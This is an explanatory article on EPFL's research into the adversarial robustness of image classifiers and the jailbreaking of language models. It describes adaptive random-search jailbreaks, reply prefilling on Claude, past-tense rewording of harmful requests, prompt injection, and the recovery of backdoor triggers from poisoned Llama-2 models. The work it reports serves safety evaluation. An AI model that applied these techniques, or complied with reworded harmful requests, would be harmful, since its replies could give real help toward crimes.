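# EPFL research on adversarial robustness and jailbreaking of large language models

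## The EPFL group and the robustness tests it began with

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce misinformation or instructions for a crime. Developers try to prevent this with refusal training, in which they fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model produce harmful content it was trained to refuse. Since 2024, the Theory of Machine Learning laboratory at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, has built jailbreaks and benchmarks to test how well refusal training withstands deliberate attacks.

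Before studying language models, the lab's members worked for years on image classifiers, a field where published defences kept failing. Much of how they test text models comes from that work, including their distrust of safety scores that look good.

### The people and their papers

Nicolas Flammarion heads the lab. Two younger researchers did much of the work with him, and both have since moved on. Maksym Andriushchenko finished a doctorate under Flammarion in 2024. According to EPFL's *Can we convince AI to answer harmful requests?* (2024), the thesis dealt partly with how to measure a neural network's resistance to small changes in its input. Andriushchenko has led a group on AI safety and alignment in Germany since September 2025, according to Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*. Francesco Croce finished a doctorate under Matthias Hein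 in Tübingen in 2023, then spent two years in Flammarion's lab. Croce's personal page lists an assistant professorship at Aalto University in Finland since October 2025.

Many of the projects were joint, so it is easy to credit the lab with too much. The 2024 attacks on language models are its own work. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) lists only EPFL affiliations, and the past-tense experiment, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), is also the lab's own. The image work involved more institutions. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) came from a team at EPFL and Tübingen, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) also involved Princeton. The AutoAttack test was developed in Tübingen, before Croce moved to Lausanne, and was published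 in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). JailbreakBench, a successor to RobustBench for language models, has twelve authors according to ML Anthology's *Croce, Francesco* page, and AgentHarm was a collaboration with the UK AI Safety Institute.

### Measuring robustness on images

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, often only slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Andriushchenko's talk slides, *AI Safety and Alignment Group*, show the classic case, in which a classifier labels a photograph a cat with 92% confidence, then labels it a vending machine with 99% confidence after a tiny change to the image.

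To make a test out of this, researchers have to fix how much the attacker may change. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label and $f_k(x)$ for the score the classifier gives to class $k$. An altered image $\hat{x}$ is an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The left-hand condition means that the top-scoring class is wrong. The right-hand condition means that no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets a value of 120 become anything from 112 to 128.

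Croce and Hein ran this test on a well-known classifier that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018. It classified 87.14% of untouched images correctly, but only 44.04% when the attack could change every pixel value by up to 8 steps. Madry's group had used adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them, and in 2020 Croce and Hein counted it among the few defences that nobody had yet defeated.

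The accuracy measured after an attack is an estimate of the model's robust accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly under every permitted change. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which makes it impractical for large ones. Researchers therefore run attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The 44.04% figure is an upper bound, because a better attack might make the model misclassify some of those images.

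### Why published defences failed

Most attacks on images follow the gradient, which shows the direction to change each pixel value to make the model more wrong. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. This procedure, called projected gradient descent, works as long as the gradient is informative. A defence can make the gradient useless without making the model more robust. The attack then fails and the robust accuracy looks high, even though the adversarial examples still exist.

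Simply multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by a large constant can make an attack fail. Every decision stays the same, but the top class's probability comes so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein give the example of a model by Matan Atzmon and colleagues, in which the gradient vanished for almost every pixel. An attack using the standard measure of error left accuracy at 79.67%, barely below the 81.30% on clean images, while a mix of different attacks brought it down to 40.22%. Atzmon's team had not greatly overestimated its model's robustness, since its own paper reported 43.17%, but other teams had.

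Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradients spoiled in some way like this. They recommended testing defences with adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs after seeing the finished defence and with full knowledge of how it works. In a static attack, the tester applies the same procedure to every model. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more published defences, even though the defenders had tried to use adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each defence needs its own tuning.

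At about the same time, Croce and Hein set out to automate as much of the testing as they could. Their test, AutoAttack, is static but combines four different attacks. Users have no settings to choose, which removes one common way of overstating a model's robustness. Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a measure of error that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks makes it misclassify that image.

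Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models whose output does not vary from run to run, nearly all from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its creators had used an attack that required far more computation. Madry's model scored just 3 points below its published figure. Robust accuracy fell to zero for a 2020 model by Tianyu Pang and colleagues, reported at 31.4%, and for a classifier of handwritten digits reported at 64.25%. Several defences that their inventors had presented as the best available were clearly weaker than Madry's from 2018.

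### Square Attack and random search

The idea behind Square Attack was later applied to text. The attacker can submit images to the classifier and see its scores but cannot look inside it. The attacker therefore has no gradient to follow and has to guess which changes to the image will work.

The method keeps track of one number, the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival:

$$L = f_y(\hat{x}) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(\hat{x}).$$

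At each step the algorithm picks a square patch of the image at random, shifts its colours as far as the limit allows, and queries the classifier again. It keeps the change if the lead has shrunk. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another square. If the lead is 0.60, for example, the algorithm keeps a change that lowers it to 0.55, then discards one that would raise it to 0.58. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, and the search stops once the lead turns negative, because the classifier is then wrong.

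This is random search, which Leonard Rastrigin introduced in 1963. In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best comparable method under the same kind of pixel limit. On some benchmarks, Square Attack also beat attacks with full access to the model. It never computes a gradient, so a spoiled gradient doesn't hinder it. On all nine handwritten-digit models that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack alone pushed accuracy below the published figure. The 2024 attacks on language models also try random changes and keep those that help, but they apply them to text, wherever a model's interface reveals enough about its probabilities.

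### RobustBench

Even with a good attack, researchers can't tell which defences work if every paper picks its own rules. RobustBench standardises the evaluation with a fixed limit on input changes for each dataset, an attacker with full knowledge of the model, AutoAttack as the common test, and a public leaderboard. Croce and colleagues ran the tests themselves rather than relying on the defenders' reported results.

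The leaderboard also excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, contain randomness, or run an optimisation loop for each image they classify. These features tend to make standard attacks fail without adding much real robustness. Croce and colleagues admit that the restrictions bias the ranking, since they shut out even good defences of the excluded types, but they accepted this to keep the ranking trustworthy.

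The restrictions do not fully answer the objection that adaptive attacks need a human. One admitted model, by Chang Xiao and colleagues, had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack, the standard test, reduced to 18.50%. Square Attack had done much better on the model than the gradient methods, a sign that something was wrong with the gradients. AutoAttack now prints a warning when it finds such a gap. When the RobustBench team reran Square Attack from many random starting points, the figure dropped to 7.40%, less than half of AutoAttack's estimate. The leaderboard also accepts lower figures from outsiders who attack a listed model in their own way.

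By 2021 RobustBench held more than 120 evaluations, and the best CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 limit had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard in July 2026. The table lists the most robust of them on each track.

| Dataset and limit on changes | Models | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
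| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in total (Euclidean distance) | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The record on the main track rose from 66.56% to 75.28%. This is progress on a fixed problem, but the best model still fails on about a quarter of the images. Robustness also lowers accuracy on clean images, of which the best conventional CIFAR-10 classifier gets 99.5% right. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, by which time much of the field had turned to language models.

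### What changes with text

For language models, Andriushchenko and colleagues state the attacker's goal in much the same form. Let $\mathcal{T}^*$ be the set of all sequences of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The model, $\text{LLM}$, turns one sequence into another. Given a harmful request $R$, the attacker's task is to

$$\text{find } P \in \mathcal{T}^* \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), R) = \text{YES}.$$

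$P$ is the prompt the attacker sends. It may contain $R$ with other text around it, or it may look different. The judge is the rule or model used to decide whether a reply counts as a jailbreak, by comparing the reply with the original request. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt gets a YES from the judge. As with images, one success is enough, so an attacker who eventually succeeds on 45 of 50 requests has a rate of 90%, however many attempts failed. A low rate may only mean that the attacker was not very good.

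Unlike the definition for images, this one doesn't limit how far $P$ may differ from $R$. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why. An image attack needs a limit because the right answer depends on the image. If the attacker replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog, "dog" is no longer a mistake. A harmful reply is harmful whatever the user typed, so an attacker may use any input, including role-play, strings of gibberish and very long prompts. Some studies even let the attacker retrain the model, which would be pointless with an image classifier. Without a limit, there is no equivalent of 8/255 at which to compare attacks or defences. The definition also allows trivial cases, such as a user pasting in a harmful text and asking the model to repeat it. This may satisfy the formula but reveals nothing new, and the field has no agreed rule for excluding such prompts.

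The other difficulty is deciding whether an attack has succeeded. This only requires comparing two labels for images, but with text somebody has to decide whether a reply is harmful, and Rando and colleagues note that non-experts struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work. Early studies searched replies for stock phrases of refusal. Later ones use another language model as the judge, which may count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, and which an attacker can sometimes fool. When Andriushchenko and colleagues read through their own results, they found a significant number of false positives from their GPT-4 judge on one model, Claude 2.1. A defence that filters replies with something similar to the judge can also score almost perfectly while missing the same cases the judge misses. A defence can also score well by refusing every request. Accuracy on unaltered images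 would reveal this in an image classifier, but no single number can reveal it in a language model that people use for thousands of different tasks.

Rando and colleagues fear another decade of work without meaningful progress. Their case is stronger against claims that a model is safe than against claims that it is vulnerable. If a person reads a reply and confirms that the model should have refused to give it, the jailbreak is real, even if the definitions are unsettled. A claim that a model resists jailbreaks has to cover every prompt anyone might write, and so far nobody has said what such a guarantee would look like.

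## Worst-case tests: attacks fitted to each model

In April 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues published simple methods for jailbreaking nearly every leading model of the time. Much of the work was finding which method suited each model.

### How the 2024 study worked

The team took 50 requests from AdvBench, a list of harmful requests that Andy Zou and colleagues had published the year before, so each request accounts for two percentage points in the results. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a jailbreak. The researchers adapted their method to each model by hand but did not rewrite it for individual requests. If they had, a high score might have reflected 50 prompts that each happened to work rather than a general weakness in the model.

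Most of the attacks combined a template, a fixed text into which any request can be inserted, with random search, the trial-and-error method behind Square Attack. On images, the search tracked the correct class's lead over other classes, while on text it tracked the log-probability of a token that would begin a compliant reply, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives that token. If a random change raises the probability from 1% to 2%, the log-probability rises from about −4.6 to −3.9, and the search keeps the change. Each new token depends on what the model has already written, so a reply that begins by agreeing often goes on to comply. Because this doesn't always happen, the judge grades the whole reply.

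On Llama-2-Chat-7B, which Meta released in 2023, the standard prompt alone never worked, but the full adaptive attack worked on all 50 requests. The attack's success rate on OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 0% with the standard prompt to 100% after the researchers adapted the attack to it. Testing with only the standard prompt would have made both models look perfectly robust.

The aim of a worst-case test is to find the most successful attack possible. As with image models, a model that resists a weaker attack may still be highly vulnerable to a stronger one. An attack success rate of 100% shows that the model can be jailbroken on all 50 requests tested, at least according to the judge used.

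### What the attacker needs

The attacks differ mainly in what the attacker must be able to see or control.

| Access | What the attacker can do with it | Where the EPFL team used it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Inspect the model's internals and compute gradients | A contest to find planted trigger strings |
| Log-probabilities | See whether a small change to the prompt helped | Open models such as Llama and Gemma, and OpenAI's GPT models |
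| Replies only | Reuse a prompt that worked on another model | Claude models |
| Control of how the reply begins | Start the model off on a compliant answer | Claude models |

Random search needs a model's log-probabilities but not its weights, so the attack could also work on some models available only through a company's interface. Anthropic's interface did not reveal log-probabilities, but it let developers write the first words of Claude's reply, a feature known as prefilling. The team reported 100% success on every Claude model it tested, using either prefilling or prompts carried over from other models.

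The attacks succeeded on 48 of the 50 requests (96%) for GPT-4 Turbo. The reported 100% success rate for Claude 2.1 is too high because the judge's false positives inflated it.

Providers can also block some attacks by changing or removing an interface feature, without retraining the model. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that OpenAI had already changed its logit-bias feature, which lets developers make chosen tokens more or less likely. The Claude results obtained through prefilling therefore apply to Claude as Anthropic offered it in 2024, and don't show how the same model would have fared without prefilling.

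### A model trained against one attack

The clearest example of why attacks should be fitted to the model is R2D2, a 7-billion-parameter model that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained to resist jailbreaks in *HarmBench*. They used adversarial training, the method that had held up best on images, and trained the model against an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Zou's group had introduced GCG alongside AdvBench. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace in a string added to the request.

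GCG is slow. It took 20 minutes to produce one attack prompt on a model of this size, far too long to start afresh at every training step. Mazeika and colleagues instead kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and went on improving them as the model changed. At each step they ran GCG on a few prompts from the pool, then adjusted the model to reduce two quantities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\bigl(1 - p(t \mid x)\bigr), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p(r \mid x).$$

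Here $x$ is the attack prompt, $t$ is the compliant text that GCG optimizes the prompt to produce, and $r$ is a standard refusal. Reducing the left-hand quantity makes the compliant text less likely, and reducing the right-hand one makes the refusal more likely. The model also received ordinary training on harmless conversations, which kept it useful.

This worked very well against GCG, which succeeded 5.9% of the time on R2D2, compared with 31.8% on Llama-2-Chat-7B. The gains were smaller against attacks less similar to GCG, and Mazeika and colleagues suggested that developers might have to train against several different kinds. Two months later, Andriushchenko and colleagues confirmed this suspicion. R2D2 resisted prompts of the form it had trained on, but it was very sensitive to prompts containing worked examples. When they switched to that form, their attack succeeded 100% of the time.

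Adversarial training has an advantage on images because the attacks used in training and testing must stay within the same small limit on pixel changes, so training against one prepares the model well for the other. With text, an attacker can switch to another form of prompt if one is blocked.

### Finding planted triggers

The same lab also used random search to win a contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure machine learning. The organisers, from ETH Zurich, had fine-tuned five copies of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, but had poisoned a quarter of the training data. In the poisoned examples, a secret string followed the request and the training rewarded a harmful answer. Each model behaved safely until someone added its secret string to a question. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest and its results, and includes the EPFL researchers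 as co-authors because they won.

Contestants had to submit one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organisers added each string to 2,300 private questions and scored the model's answers with a reward model, a separate program that gives safe answers high scores and harmful ones low scores. They averaged the scores for each model, and the entry with the lowest sum of the five averages won.

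Random search would have been difficult here without help, because the models' vocabulary of 32,001 tokens allows about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ five-token sequences. Trying them all at a thousand per second would take roughly a trillion years.

The EPFL team found a way to discard nearly all of the tokens beforehand. A language model stores each token as an embedding, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in this case) that training gradually adjusts. All five models had started from the same embeddings. The secret string turned up unusually often in the poisoned data, so the team guessed that training had moved its tokens further than most. For each token $i$ and each pair of models $r$ and $s$, they measured the distance between the two embeddings,

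$$\|v_i^r - v_i^s\|_2 .$$

Either of the two models' secret strings could have caused a large distance, so the team compared each model with all four others and kept only the tokens that ranked near the top every time. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth.

| Candidate tokens | Possible five-token sequences | Time at 1,000 tries a second |
|---|---|---|
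| 32,001 (full vocabulary) | $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ | about a trillion years |
| 480 | $2.5 \times 10^{13}$ | about 800 years |
| 62 | 916 million | 11 days |
| 33 | 39 million | 11 hours |

Random search builds on partial successes, so it doesn't need to try every sequence and could easily handle the smaller spaces. For two of the models, the team also used gradients to choose promising tokens.

The EPFL entry won with a total of −33.414, ahead of −29.695 for the runner-up and −20.449 for third place. The five models scored +12.049 with no string added and −37.733 with the planted strings, so the entry came close to the planted strings but did not match them overall. A version that Andriushchenko and colleagues reran for their paper scored −30.22.

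On one of the five models, the EPFL team's string did more damage than the planted trigger (a score of −7.089 against −5.184), although the two had no tokens in common. The team was looking for a hidden trigger but found a different weakness, much closer to an ordinary jailbreak. The runner-up recovered that model's planted trigger exactly. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a contestant has found the planted trigger.

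It's also doubtful how well the method would work in a real case of poisoning. Rando and colleagues point out that an investigator is unlikely to have several models that started from the same embeddings but were trained on different poisoned data. Without them, the step that cut the candidates from 32,001 to a few dozen isn't possible.

### What a score of 100% leaves open

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists but doesn't measure how often ordinary users run into it. The 50 AdvBench requests are not a sample of what people type, and few users would adapt a template to one model and then run an automated search. But that effort may not deter someone determined to misuse the model, especially after somebody else has published the method.

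The score also doesn't measure whether the reply would help a criminal. Mazeika and colleagues drew 20 AdvBench requests at random, and one of the researchers was able to answer half of them by spending ten minutes on each with Google. For those requests, a jailbreak shows that refusal training failed, but the attacker may gain little over a search engine. For the other half, even a 10 out of 10 doesn't show that the reply would help, because the language model that judges it hasn't checked that the instructions work.

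### The trouble with comparing hand-fitted attacks

Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks are necessary because different models have different weak points. Some are vulnerable to a particular kind of prompt, while others have an interface feature that an attacker can use. A fixed test will miss many of these weaknesses.

The main objection is that nobody can compare the results. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) cites the EPFL paper as evidence that adaptive testing takes significant human effort. If one team spends a month on a model and another spends an afternoon on a different one, the gap between their scores may reflect the effort rather than the models. Schwinn and colleagues want public leaderboards and shared test procedures, like those RobustBench provided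 for images. They also want reviewers to discourage attacks that have no public code or don't belong to an established benchmark.

Small choices in how a test is run can distort comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum length of a model's response could shift the measured success rate by up to 30% when the test looks for stock phrases of refusal. Rando and colleagues argue in their position paper that commercial models add another problem because companies update them without notice, so other researchers can't repeat the test on the same version.

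Still, Schwinn and colleagues don't want to give up adaptive attacks, which they call crucial for reliable evaluation. They cite the EPFL results, which suggest that purely automated tests overestimate robustness. Automated attacks usually have success rates well below 100%, even on undefended models, but the EPFL team got close to 100% by combining automated search with prompts designed by people.

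Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tried to get both benefits at once. They set a common limit on what a prompt may look like, then adapted each attack to that limit before comparing them. The limit is meant to do for text roughly what 8/255 does for images, and it rests on how unusual a prompt's word pairs are. From a trillion tokens of ordinary text and code, they counted how often each token follows each other token, which gives a probability $P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})$ for every pair. For a stretch of eight tokens, the perplexity is

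$$\left( \prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})} \right)^{1/7}.$$

If every token in the stretch had a 1-in-100 chance of following the one before, the perplexity would be 100. A prompt counts as a valid attack only if its perplexity stays below 38,276, a threshold that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. Strings of gibberish usually exceed it. Attackers also can't prefill the reply, and all the models get the same safety instructions. Boreiko and colleagues record how much computation each attack needs, so readers can tell attacks that succeed with little computation from those that need a lot.

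They tested five attacks on ten open models. These are three of them, averaged over all ten:

| Attack | Success without the limit | Success after adapting to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The EPFL attack | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request | 13% | 13% |

On Llama-2-Chat-7B, the EPFL attack's success rate fell further, from 82% to 63%. The 82% is already below the original 100%, but Boreiko and colleagues used different requests and a different judge. The limit makes attacks harder, but the EPFL attack still succeeded far more often than the others.

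The comparison still depended on human skill. Boreiko and colleagues' first attempts to adapt the EPFL attack to the limit were weaker, and they settled on the final version after talking to the attack's authors. Without that conversation, the table would have made the models look safer than they are. A real attacker can also ignore the limit unless the company has installed such a filter.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to rank models by their scores in the 2024 study. The scores would hardly produce a ranking anyway, since nearly all of them were at or close to 100%. But the objection doesn't weaken the finding that each of those models was vulnerable.

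### Google's tests and later studies

EPFL says the work informed the development of Google's Gemini 1.5, and points to Google's technical report on that model. Google has since tested later models with similar attacks. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. One of the attacks uses the same principle as the EPFL search, adding random tokens to the hidden instructions and keeping them if they make success more likely.

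Gemini 2.0 Flash resisted both that attack and one that writes increasingly persuasive text better than Gemini 1.5 Flash did. But it did not improve against every kind of attack, because attackers could exploit its greater ability with other attacks written in natural language. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind now runs a set of adaptive attacks continuously against successive versions of Gemini.

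Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but they think worst-case security has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful replies under a strong enough attack. Later work on defences supports them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

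Such testing may soon become easier. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues ruled out automating adaptive attacks, but in *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The *Claudini* researchers argue that anyone proposing a defence should at least test it against this kind of automated search.

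## A controlled experiment: harmful requests in the past tense

The attacks in the April 2024 study took skill to build, and many needed the model's log-probabilities. Three months later, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported a jailbreak that needs only the model's replies and no fitting to the model. They took requests that models refuse and rephrased them in the past tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, they say they wanted to expose a gap in refusal training rather than build the strongest attack. If the training had taught models to recognise harmful requests in general, a change of tense should make little difference.

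### The design and the results

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, in ten categories such as fraud, malware and harassment. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each request as 20 differently worded questions about the past. A request counted as jailbroken if the model being tested gave a harmful reply to at least one of the 20. GPT-4, Meta's Llama-3 70B and a simple rule that looks for stock refusal phrases each judged the replies separately. The researchers then repeated the experiment with questions about the future.

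The table gives the attack success rates. The direct and future-tense columns use the GPT-4 judge.

| Model | Direct | Past, GPT-4 judge | Past, Llama-3 judge | Past, rule | Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 32% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 61% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 73% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 68% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 70% | 39% |
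| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 80% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 79% | 94% |

The measured success rate of past-tense requests to GPT-4o varies widely by judge, at 88%, 65% or 73%. The rule-based judge is the least reliable, since it counted 34% of direct requests to GPT-4o mini as jailbreaks, while GPT-4 counted 1%. But the past tense raised the success rate on every model under all three judges.

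Llama-3 8B resisted best, but the researchers had also given it a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) telling it to avoid harmful content. The other models ran with their default prompts.

GPT-4o was slightly more vulnerable to past-tense requests than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, although it resisted an older attack, GCG, far better. GCG strings that other researchers had optimized on a different model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to GPT-4o, according to the Llama-3 judge.

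### Some requests resist much more than others

With GPT-4o, a single past-tense question succeeded on 57% of the requests. Suppose that every request had this same 57% chance on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would then be

$$1 - (1 - 0.57)^{20} = 1 - 0.43^{20} \approx 0.99999995 .$$

Twelve of the 100 requests failed on all 20 attempts. If every request had the same chance of success per attempt, five attempts would have jailbroken 98.5% of them, and 20 would have jailbroken practically all. The requests must therefore differ widely, with some succeeding almost every time and others hardly ever. A request with a 3% chance per attempt, for example, would fail 20 times in a row more often than not. Requests that fail 20 times can still succeed with more attempts. On the 50 AdvBench requests from the earlier study, the researchers reached 100% on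 GPT-4o by allowing 100 attempts.

For most models the attack worked on nearly every request about malware, economic harm, fraud or government decisions. It worked less well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that requests in these categories contain more words that trigger a refusal in any tense. They did not test this, but later work gives it some support. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), replacing words in harmful prompts removed between 8% and 20% of refusals, depending on model size, so word choice seems to matter but does not explain most refusals. The attack also worked less well on very specific requests, such as one for a poem about a particular event, than on requests that needed only general knowledge.

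### More than the tense changed

The original requests are commands and the rewordings are questions, so the experiment changed the grammatical mood as well as the tense. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, separated the two by rewriting the same 100 requests in seven other forms. The table shows results for five of the eight forms on two small models. The Gemma-2 2B column gives the share of requests that the model complied with. The team trained the Llama model using refusals of commands only, and its column gives the share of requests that succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

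| Form of the request | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B, trained to refuse commands |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 0% | 0% |
| Question, present tense | 11% | 38% |
| Question, future tense | 12% | 40% |
| Question, past tense | 17% | 58% |
| Conditional (a hypothetical) | 24% | 85% |

In both models, turning the command into a present-tense question accounts for about two thirds of the past-tense effect. The past tense adds the rest, and the future tense adds almost nothing. If larger models behave similarly, much of GPT-4o's jump from 1% to 88% came from phrasing the request as a question.

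The comparison between past and future doesn't have this problem, because both versions are questions. Past-tense requests succeeded more often than future-tense ones on all eight models, by 27 points on GPT-4o and 48 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper's appendix repeats the past-tense instructions where the future-tense ones should be, so it doesn't show how the researchers produced the future-tense questions. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) also found the past tense more effective than the future tense on three image generators, although its success rates are inconsistent with one another.

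Klerings and colleagues tested 16 open models, including some from 2025, and the conditional was the most successful form on every one. Compared with commands, it raised the success rate by between 15 points (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B, a Swiss model that EPFL helped to develop). The past tense is thus one case of a wider weakness.

### Training the weakness away, at a price

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested whether a model can learn to refuse past-tense requests. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. They mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. They measured overrefusal with 100 harmless requests on topics similar to those of the harmful ones.

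| Share of refusal examples in the training mix | Past-tense attack success (GPT-4 judge) | Overrefusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Every mix contained the same 394 refusals, while the number of ordinary conversations ranged from about 19,300 in the 2% mix to about 900 in the 30% mix. With the 2% mix, GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on both measures than Llama-3 8B, which had a 27% attack success rate and 19% overrefusal. The 5% mix stopped the attack on all the test requests, but the model then refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests.

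These harmless requests deliberately resemble harmful ones, so the model would refuse everyday questions less often than it refuses these. Because the requests are commands in the present tense, the test could not show whether the model had started to refuse genuine questions about history, the most obvious risk of teaching it to refuse questions about the past.

The fine-tuning also worked on past-tense versions of requests the model hadn't seen, but the researchers did not test whether it helped against other kinds of rewording. Developers can't collect examples of every wording, so some have tried to train models to refuse harmful requests however they are worded. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), researchers pair each direct request with a disguised version and train the model to give both the same refusal.

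### Reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. They work through a request at length before answering, and OpenAI had trained them to consider its usage policies as they do. The past-tense attack still succeeded on 84% of requests with o1-mini and 78% with o1-preview with GPT-4 as the judge, and on 50% for both models with Llama-3 as the judge. The future-tense version succeeded on 45% of requests with o1-mini and 56% with o1-preview, as judged by GPT-4.

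Andriushchenko and Flammarion read the replies and found many of them less useful to an attacker than one would expect from the scores. For instance, a model asked for a harmful article might describe in general terms how people write such articles. In the successful jailbreaks, summaries of the model's reasoning often showed it recognizing that the request might be harmful, then answering because the request concerned the past.

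Later models may not give such vague answers when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 28 jailbreaks reduced the performance of Anthropic's models on five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% on average, while the more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. Benchmark scores don't measure how helpful a harmful answer is, but the researchers advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making strong models much less capable.

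### What explains the gap

In 2023 Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two general reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be helpful and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can make these aims conflict, for instance by insisting that the reply begin with agreement. The second is mismatched generalization. A model can process far more kinds of input than its safety training covers, so it may be able to answer a harmful request in a rare language or a simple code without having learned to refuse it in that form. Andriushchenko and Flammarion place the past tense under mismatched generalization. They did not add instructions that exploit competing objectives, though doing so would probably have raised the scores.

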